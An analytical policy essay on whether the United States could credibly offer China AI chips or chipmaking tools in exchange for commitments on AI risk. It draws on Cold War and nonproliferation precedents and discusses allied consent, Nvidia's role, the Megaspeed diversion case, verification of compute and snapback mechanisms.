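CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest Cold War parallel for sharing an embargo with allies. It met in Paris from 1950 to 1994 to coordinate Western restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. By the mid-1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and each government enforced them under its own laws. To allow the sale of a listed item, a government asked the others for an exception, which any one of them could block.

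The veto helped Washington keep goods on the lists, but only while the other members were willing to respect it. During the Korean War they had agreed to restrict more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. After failing to persuade the United States to end this difference, Britain announced in May 1957 that it would drop the extra restrictions anyway, and most of the other members followed. The United States kept a complete embargo until 1971, when President Nixon relaxed it to improve relations with Beijing. By then China had been buying from Western Europe and Japan for years, so Nixon's concession mattered as a political signal but gave China little that it could not get elsewhere.

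The 1982 dispute over a Siberian gas pipeline resembles the MATCH Act even more closely. West European companies had contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline, which would bring Soviet gas to their countries. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences. The pipeline's turbines used a General Electric design, so the order covered manufacturers in Britain, France, Italy and West Germany.

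All four governments backed their companies. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Britain used a law that protected its businesses from foreign interference. Washington penalised several of the companies but could not stop the deliveries. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, after the allies had agreed to study their trade with the Soviet bloc together, though France denied having agreed to this. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

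The episode cost American companies business, including Soviet orders for pipelaying machines that Caterpillar lost to Komatsu of Japan. It also set Washington against Britain, Italy and West Germany a year before they were due to receive American missiles.

Washington has more power over foreign companies now than it had in 1982. A French company could then make the crucial turbine parts without further American help, whereas TSMC cannot make advanced chips without American tools. That may be why TSMC dropped Huawei as a customer so quickly. But Taiwan's government did not tell TSMC to resist, and nobody knows what ASML would do if the Dutch government told it to ignore an American order.

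### Who owns what Washington would trade

Cold War bargaining over missiles also depended on allies, who had to agree to host the missiles before the United States could use them as a threat. But the United States owned the Pershing IIs, so it could promise to destroy them and then do so with much less need for allied consent.

One exception in the same negotiations was West Germany's 72 older Pershing Ia missiles, whose nuclear warheads were held by the United States. In 1987 Moscow insisted that these missiles be eliminated too, but the American negotiators refused to bargain over another country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute that August by promising to dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The INF Treaty did not cover the West German missiles, so Moscow had to rely on a promise from a government that was not a party to it.

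Much of what China wants from the semiconductor industry is in the position of those 72 missiles.

| What China might ask for | Who makes it | Who can release it | Who can withhold it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI chips | TSMC, to an American design | Washington | Washington |
| High-bandwidth memory | Two Korean companies and one American | Washington, under its claim to jurisdiction | Washington, if the Korean companies comply |
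| Immersion lithography machines | ASML | The Hague | The Hague, or Washington if The Hague does not resist |
| Japanese etching and coating tools | Tokyo Electron and others | Tokyo | Tokyo, or Washington if Tokyo does not resist |

Washington could approve the H200 without another government's consent, even though the chip came from Taiwan. It could not offer ASML's machines on its own. If it lifted every American restriction on chipmaking tools, Chinese factories could buy from Applied Materials, but ASML would still need a Dutch licence to sell them the lithography machines whose absence limits them most.

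The Dutch government might be glad to let ASML sell more to China. Japan might be less willing, since it is much closer to China and worries more about the Chinese military. Each government could also ask for something in return, or make a separate deal with China. China could offer the Netherlands a steady supply of Nexperia's chips, or Japan rare earths, without promising anything about AI. If an ally accepted, the United States would have less left to trade, as happened in 1957.

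The MATCH Act would make it even harder to offer chipmaking tools in a deal. For five years, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the covered tools and certify to Congress every year that it was reviewing license applications under a presumption of denial. A president who wanted to trade general access to these tools for limits on Chinese AI would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

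Restoring a control after a failed deal would also depend on allies. Suppose the three governments relaxed their tool controls, and American intelligence later found that China was secretly training a model that broke the agreement. Washington would have to convince The Hague and Tokyo, perhaps with evidence it did not want to share, and they would have to write new rules while their companies lost orders. The Dutch controls took seven months to come into force after the understanding of January 2023. Under the revised MATCH Act, allies could have up to 300 days, including the extension, and Chinese factories would buy tools in the meantime.

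Chipmaking tools offer longer-lasting leverage than AI chips. A lithography machine needs regular repairs, spare parts and software updates, so its maker can still hurt the buyer years after delivery by withdrawing its engineers. But for the machines that matter most, those engineers work for the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The need for allied consent could make an American promise more believable to Beijing. A new president can stop Nvidia's licences in a day, but to stop sales of Dutch machines to China, the president would have to persuade a Dutch government that had just regained a large export market, or repeat Reagan's attempt to overrule the allies. China might trust an agreement on tools more than one on chips, and the United States would take a greater risk in signing it.

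## How far the controls depend on companies

The US government can allow Nvidia's chips to be sold to China without an ally's consent, but it needs Nvidia to sell them. Private companies design the chips, sell them, check the buyers and run the data centres where customers can rent them. Private companies also built American missiles during the Cold War, but they stood to gain from the weapons the government was threatening to deploy.

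### Arms makers and chip makers

Martin Marietta built the Pershing II for the US Army. The government paid for the design work and then for the missiles, so the company earned more as the programme grew and would lose orders if a treaty ended it. Contractors in that position lobbied to keep their weapons, which is part of the trap Hayes described. Until a deal was close, though, their lobbying helped the negotiators, because a rival that saw contractors and their allies in Congress defend a programme had more reason to believe it would go ahead if the talks failed.

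Nvidia has to apply the export controls even though it earns more when they are looser. It must work out which rule covers each product, identify the buyer and turn down sales it would like to make, all without government pay. When Nvidia lobbies, it asks Washington to loosen the controls now, whether or not China gives anything in return. Beijing can follow this lobbying in the news and may hope to get looser controls without making a concession.

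The same lobbying could make a promise to relax the controls more believable, because a company with billions of dollars in Chinese sales would fight any president who tried to stop those sales. But Nvidia could not prevent the April 2025 ban on selling its H20 chip to China.

Other American companies want tighter controls. AI developers compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's output, and OpenAI, like Amodei, backs the three chip bills in Congress, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

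### Chips that fit just under the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips working together, and slow connections make that harder. About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing power of its A100 but slower connections. The H800 followed in 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so its engineers evidently coped with the slower connections.

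In October 2023 BIS dropped its limit on the speed of connections between chips and restricted chips mainly by processing power. The new rule did not limit memory speed, so Nvidia then designed the H20 with faster memory than the H100.

| Chip for China | Original chip | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Connection speed, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Same processing power |
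| H800 | H100 | Connection speed, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second | Same processing power for AI |
| H20 | H100 | Processing power, by about 85 per cent | Memory speed, up from 3,350 to 4,000 gigabytes a second |

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it the next day. BIS did not require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit the limits, until April 2025.

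Nvidia broke no law by designing these chips. After the Washington Naval Conference of 1922 restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons, the big navies similarly built cruisers of almost exactly that size. But their governments had accepted the limit as part of a bargain. With AI chips, an American company works around a limit that its own government wants to keep, and China can buy some of what Washington might have traded for a Chinese commitment.

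A chips-for-cooperation deal that allowed sales up to a fixed performance level would give manufacturers the same incentive to improve whatever the agreement did not measure. BIS could keep adjusting the limits, as it does now, but under a deal Beijing might regard each adjustment as a broken promise. In 2023 the press expected BIS to update the controls at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

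### Nvidia's part in writing the terms

Nvidia also tries to change the rules. In late 2025 it opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence legislation, and within days Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China. The timing does not prove that lobbying caused either decision.

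There is better evidence that Nvidia worked closely with the Commerce Department on the terms of sale. Tim Teter, its general counsel, testified under oath to the leaders of two House committees on 2 December 2026. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and put their edits into a proposal for Washington. He said Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had driven the push to sell the H200 in China.

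Officials often consult the companies that will have to follow a rule, and Nvidia knew its customers better than the officials did. But through Nvidia, Chinese buyers had a chance to shape an American concession while their government promised nothing in return. Martin Marietta, which made the Pershing II missile, did not ask Soviet generals how the limits on it should be worded.

### Resellers that check each other

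Once a chip leaves Nvidia, other companies decide where it goes. Server makers build the chips into computers, which they sell to distributors or to cloud companies that rent them out. Each company has to check its own customer, and each makes money only if it approves the sale.

The United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but not its Californian subsidiary, Aivres. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a New York Times investigation described in Pao (2026), *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*. The newspaper found that the computers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Nvidia replied that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known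 partners that help it follow the rules, but a well-known partner can still belong to a blacklisted group.

Responsibility inside Nvidia was also unclear. AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter testified that several people shared responsibility for export controls and no single executive was in overall charge of them. But according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026), lawmakers said Huang had told them, when they interviewed him the day before Teter's interview, that Teter was ultimately responsible. Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s it had shipped ended up, Evans reports, whereas the US Army always knew where its Pershing IIs were.

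### The Megaspeed case

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2023, including more than 136,000 processors. American investigators suspected it of smuggling chips into China. They also looked into who owned it, because sellers needed a licence to supply it even in Singapore if its parent company was Chinese. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No charges or court filings were public on 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

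The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

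*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less flattering version published by the New York Times. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents and wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied that the agents should handle the case strictly by the book. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

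The joint statement mentions neither the emails nor a pause. In both accounts, the Justice Department took over, but the link to Nvidia's approach is based largely on what unnamed officials said. Even in their version, the Justice Department, not Nvidia, asked for the pause.

In November 2026 Nvidia's board opened an investigation into Huang, and he resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Nobody had found that he broke export rules. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump assured it that his return would not threaten national security.

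Hours later the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Anyone who wants to sell them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say that any diversion had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. McGuire questioned whether the listing covered AI chips, because it lacked a footnote that usually extends such restrictions to goods made abroad. BIS answered that its existing rules covered the chips.

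Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government blacklisted the firm. That counts in Nvidia's favour, although Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records. For those seventeen months, a private company's decision took the place of a public ban, and other sellers could not learn from the blacklist that Megaspeed was a concern.

The delay had political causes too. Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for it, but Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. If that was the reason, the delay fits the unwritten bargain over minerals. But Washington can hardly ask for much in return for a concession it never announces, especially when Beijing can't tell whether the delay is a concession or the result of slow or divided administration.

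The government does prosecute smugglers. According to the joint statement, it has charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS filed its rule on remote access a week before it blacklisted Megaspeed. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that no one could ship to it without a licence.

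The new rule gets around this by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to supply AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The Bureau reviews applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence then, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

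A seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. But BIS relies on sellers and operators to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, and to act on what they find, which may mean that a data centre in Malaysia has to turn away the tenant that provides most of its revenue.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social networks show to their users. ByteDance and Alibaba run very large ones. The same chips can often also train language models, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its tenant was running.

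The rule's threshold, about 760 H200s, may also influence how companies build data centres. BIS counts several sites as one if they are networked to share work. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. That is ordinary legal advice, but an operator could go further and keep several unconnected sites, each just under the threshold.

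Under the second part, AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their purpose, unless the customer is American. BIS requires this because it considers the risk of diversion in those countries unacceptable. The requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave instead of relying on the seller's judgement. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

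The third part concerns foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the firms that package the finished chips. A Chinese customer can order through a shell company in another country or disguise what a chip is for. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip matching one Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

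BIS had responded with the *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they had specific grounds to think otherwise. One such ground was confirmation from an approved packaging company that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

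The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries where AI chips require a licence. Lee (2026) reports in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* that the rule sharply narrows a "fast track" for orders from third countries, which could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

Companies that fear punishment may do more than a rule requires. Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments to Southeast Asia, even though the rule provides for licences. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made contestable statements about whether some earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers were legal, which gives operators another reason to be careful. This caution helps Washington enforce the controls, but it could get in the way if Washington later wanted to relax them.

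### When permission is not enough

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ran into this problem. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps, the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions. Iran needed foreign banks to finance its trade, but most large European banks still avoided doing business there.

They had good reasons, since other American sanctions remained in force and a dollar payment passing through New York could still violate them. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London in May 2016 to reassure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had earlier run the US Treasury's work on sanctions, replied in the Wall Street Journal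 that HSBC had no intention of doing any new business in Iran.

That spring, Iran's central bank governor complained that his country had gained almost nothing from the deal. He was exaggerating, since Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within about a year. Refineries wanted the oil and found ways to pay for it. Companies were slower to commit to projects that would take years, and the banks that stayed away turned out to have judged the risk well. Iran Air ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus under US Treasury licences, but only three had arrived when Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and the Treasury moved to revoke the licences.

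Nvidia is much more eager to sell to China than HSBC was to return to Iran. But it has other customers for a limited supply of chips, and the January 2026 rule forbids exports that would delay American orders. Nvidia suddenly halted licensed H200 shipments in November, which shows that a valid licence does not guarantee deliveries.

American cloud companies are in a similar position to the banks. If a deal allowed them to rent computing power to Chinese AI developers, they might earn a little more revenue but would risk fines, congressional hearings and a sudden change of policy. Their lawyers would probably advise caution after Megaspeed.

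Buyers can also hold back. A Chinese company that avoids Nvidia's chips because it fears another cut-off is making the same judgement about Washington that the European banks made in 2016.

In a deal over AI chips, the US government can promise only to let companies sell them, not that the companies will deliver. It could destroy its Pershing II missiles without the consent of Martin Marietta, which made them. If China slowed its AI companies in return for licences covering a million chips, and Nvidia then delivered 200,000, the United States would have kept its word, but China would have only a fifth of the chips it had expected.

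## What a credible offer of chips for cooperation would need

A chips-for-cooperation offer would ease chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI risk. For the offer to be credible, Washington has to list the products it will license, Beijing has to prefer the offer to waiting, and Washington has to be able to limit the damage if China cheats.

### What each government would need

In the earlier illustration of slow substitution, relief from the controls was worth 500 to China, so Beijing should have accepted limits on AI that cost it 200. That assumed the relief would last. Suppose instead that Beijing sees a probability q that it will last, expects to gain nothing otherwise, and bears the full cost of the limits either way. It should then accept only if:

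q × 500 > 200

Beijing would need to see more than a 40 per cent chance that Washington will keep its promise. If China finds substitutes quickly, relief is worth only 167, so even a certain promise would not justify limits that cost China 200. A smaller demand, costing China 100, would still require about 60 per cent confidence. The most Washington can ask for therefore falls as Chinese chips improve, and falls further if Beijing doubts its word.

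Washington's difficulty is that its payment makes China stronger. It needs to know whether China is keeping its side of the bargain, and it needs to stop paying before a breach becomes expensive. Together, the two governments' needs give seven conditions:

- the offer is worth more to China than waiting;
- Washington can observe whether China is complying;
- the chips arrive in stages;
- the supply can stop soon after a breach;
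- a later president or Congress cannot easily withdraw the offer while China complies;
- the allies whose companies make the goods consent to the sales;
- the companies deliver.

The allies matter little if the offer consists of Nvidia's chips, but a great deal if it includes chipmaking tools. As for the companies, the two governments could count chips delivered instead of licences issued, and increase China's obligations as deliveries grow. If only a fifth of the chips arrived, China would owe only the first part of what it had promised. This would work for a commitment that can be carried out in steps, such as opening more data centres to inspectors each quarter.

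Washington would also have to choose a product that keeps its value. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to the performance of China's own, to keep the American advantage in computing power fixed. China would then get better chips over time, but they would always be only somewhat better than Huawei's. That is a reasonable basis for ordinary sales but a weak inducement for China to slow down its AI companies.

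### Why the safest supply is worth less to Beijing

The more easily Washington can cut off a supply of chips, the safer the deal is for the United States and the less valuable it is to Beijing, which has to plan for an American president cutting off the supply without good reason.

A remote switch would let Washington disable exported chips that it cannot take back, but it would also give Chinese companies a strong reason not to buy them. Beijing has already raised the issue with Nvidia. On 31 July 2025, little more than two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get licences for its H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door for tracking it or switching it off. American lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported AI chips that May. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches.

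Suppose Washington promises China the use of 400,000 AI chips over two years, and China breaks the agreement at month twelve. If the chips are H200s, they would add about a seventh to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. Washington could deliver them all at the start, send 50,000 at the end of each quarter, or rent China the same number in data centres that American companies control. A chip-month is one chip available for one month.

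| | All at the start | Equal quarterly deliveries | Rented in US-controlled data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips China has after the breach, if Washington acts at once | 400,000 | 200,000 | None |
| If Washington finds out six months later | 400,000 | 300,000 | None |
| If Washington finds out twelve months later | 400,000 | 400,000 | None |
| Chip-months available to China in the first year | 4.8 million | 0.9 million | 4.8 million |

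The second and third rows show that staged delivery protects Washington only if it detects a breach quickly. If detection took a year, the shorter end of CSIS's forecast, China would get as many chips from quarterly deliveries as from delivery up front.

The last row shows the advantage of renting for Beijing. Chinese developers could use all 400,000 chips from the first day, so in the first year they would get more than five times as much use from them as under quarterly deliveries. Over the full two years, renting would provide 9.6 million chip-months, compared with 4.2 million from quarterly deliveries. Beijing might therefore prefer to rent if it expected the agreement to last. But Chinese companies would own the delivered chips and could run them for several more years, whatever Washington did, so Beijing would want deliveries if it expected the agreement to collapse.

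Washington could also make the early deliveries smaller, but this would shift risk to Beijing without reducing the overall risk. If Washington sent about 11,000 chips in the first quarter and made each later delivery about 11,000 chips larger than the last, China would have about 111,000 after a year instead of 200,000. China would then have more to lose by cheating, but it would also have to keep its promises for a year in return for little more than a quarter of the promised chips.

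A mix of owned and rented chips might be easier to accept. China could receive a modest number to keep and rent a larger number, so that ending the rentals would hurt but still leave it with some chips. Alternatively, a third country that neither government controls could host the chips, though Beijing would have to trust that country to resist American pressure.

### What inspectors could check now

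How quickly a breach could be detected depends on what China has promised. China might agree to cap the size of its largest training runs, delay a model or let outsiders test it. American companies would probably have to accept the same checks.

The simplest task is counting chips in data centres that China has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that inspectors could start at once by visiting the sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring on its own. The strictest audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet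 feasible.

It is harder to establish what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its computations and let inspectors rerun a sample to see if the results match. The inspectors would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check declared work from a data centre's network traffic. Equipment at the boundary records the time and a short digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, and the operator later has to show that its declared work would have produced that traffic. The method does not detect undeclared computers.

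Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips, for example, but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed to train one model across many groups. Existing equipment would need only minor changes, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Washington could deliver chips on condition that China installed them this way. But the offer would be less attractive to Beijing because it would rather use Huawei's chips to run finished models.

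Hidden chips are the largest gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips would be one in forty of those in the example above. Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it searched only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

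Inspectors could monitor newly delivered chips fairly well, because Washington would know how many it had sent and where they were supposed to go. They would have more trouble with chips already smuggled into China, whose owners have strong reasons not to register them.

How much this matters depends on the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a US–China agreement drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Enforcing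 that rule means looking for about $500,000 worth of equipment. A cap on only the largest runs would be much easier to check, since they use 100,000 chips or more, although developers are getting better at spreading one run across many smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even if governments need it soon, provided they want it badly enough to give inspectors access. Most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. But in November 2024 they estimated that one device, a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, might take less than two years to design and test. Technicians could add it to existing chips.

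### How delivered chips shorten the time to respond

Even perfect detection is useful only if Washington has time to react. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement in which two countries pause their most advanced AI development and one of them secretly resumes. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts with a follower six months behind the leader. It progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader:

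follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the second term. That term shrinks toward zero as the gap closes, so the follower, which starts only six months behind, needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

During the pause both countries keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. After two years of pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's position. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, it has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example that happens when the response time falls to 6.9 months, almost nineteen months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and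 doubling that cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, the agreement holds for about 25 months.

These figures come from an invented scenario, and the values that each country attaches to winning are assumptions. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to offer China chips in return for cooperation. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind in capability would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve if it had as much computing power as the leader, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A delivery of 400,000 chips would leave China far short of the United States in computing power. But each delivery would leave Washington a little less time to respond to a breach, so Washington would need better monitoring as the deal progressed.

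### The reactors promised to North Korea

The United States has tried trading technology for a rival's cooperation before. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its production of plutonium, which it could have used for bombs. It shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger ones and closed the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. In return, Washington promised to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suitable for making weapons material. The target date was 2003. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

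The negotiators divided the exchange into stages. International inspectors watched the frozen sites from the start. North Korea would have to account fully for its past plutonium production after builders had completed a significant part of the first new reactor, but before receiving any key nuclear components. It would finish dismantling the old reactors only when the new ones were complete.

The schedule then slipped. Republicans won control of both houses of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them considered the agreement a reward for blackmail. The Clinton administration had not submitted the agreement as a treaty and struggled to get money for the oil, which often arrived late. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay for most of the construction through an international consortium. Work at the site stalled after a North Korean submarine ran aground in South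 Korea in September 1996, and the builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002. Washington waited until 2000 to lift most of the trade restrictions it had promised to ease.

In October 2002 American officials visiting North Korea confronted the government about a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans admitted to it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped supplying oil after the November shipment. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and moved to restart the old reactor, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The consortium never finished either of the new reactors.

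Former officials still disagree about whether North Korea always intended to cheat on the 1994 Agreed Framework or lost faith in it because the United States moved so slowly. The agreement did keep the Yongbyon reactor idle for eight years. Staging the benefits also limited what North Korea gained, since it burned the oil it received but never got a reactor. Rented computing power is much like the oil, because the buyer uses it up as it arrives and the supplier can stop providing it within weeks.

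Inspectors in North Korea monitored the plutonium sites but missed the enrichment programme, which was elsewhere. An agreement that monitored only China's declared data centres would similarly miss undeclared ones. North Korea also showed that a country can reverse a freeze about as quickly as a supplier can stop deliveries, and Chinese developers could resume a paused training run in days. China would be harder to satisfy than North Korea, which was desperately short of energy and could not build the reactors it was offered.

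### Who can bind the United States

American law cannot fully protect Beijing from a reversal of US policy. A president can ease chip controls by having BIS rewrite a rule, and the next president can reverse the change just as fast. A treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have left treaties without seeking its approval, as George W. Bush did with the ABM Treaty in 2002.

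An act of Congress would last longer. In 2000 Congress agreed to give China permanent access to normal tariffs, replacing a yearly decision that had made Chinese exporters nervous for two decades. Later presidents still raised tariffs on Chinese goods under other statutes. A law on chips could direct the Commerce Department to license an agreed number each quarter unless the government formally found China in breach. A hostile president might still find another legal reason to stop the exports, but would have to state it publicly and might have to defend it in court.

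The timing for such an offer is poor. Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and their leaders presented the result as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby, according to Rhodium Group. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and Gregory Meeks, who complained that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip, is in line to lead the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A two-year delivery schedule starting in early 2027 would also run until around the time Trump's successor takes office.

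Congress is also writing its own restrictions. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Nanos and colleagues expect further legislation on remote access, which would make a later offer of rented computing power harder to arrange.

The Chip Security Act could both help and hinder an offer. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether anyone has diverted them, such as signals that reveal a chip's location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose on-site audits instead of signals, but the bill describes these only as "periodic". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects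 that a buyer with advance notice could move the evidence before the auditors arrived.

In the same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

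Tracking would make smuggling harder, which would raise the value of legal access. It would also help Washington confirm that delivered chips were still at their declared sites, though not what they were computing. China's questioning of Nvidia in 2025 suggests that Beijing would regard a chip that reports its location as a security risk. The two governments might have to agree to let Chinese officials examine the tracking device and to use only a device that could not switch the chip off.

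### Snapback on both sides

A snapback is a rule agreed in advance that restores restrictions if the other side breaks the deal. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusually strong one. If a participant complained of serious Iranian violations, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not block the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

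A snapback could automatically halt the next delivery of chips and close accounts that rent computing power, so a president would not have to choose between enforcing the agreement and keeping good relations with Beijing. But it could not recover chips already in China. Beijing would worry that an American president might invent a violation, so it would probably insist that someone else judge the evidence. A panel with members from both countries could deadlock, and an outside judge would need intelligence that neither government likes to share.

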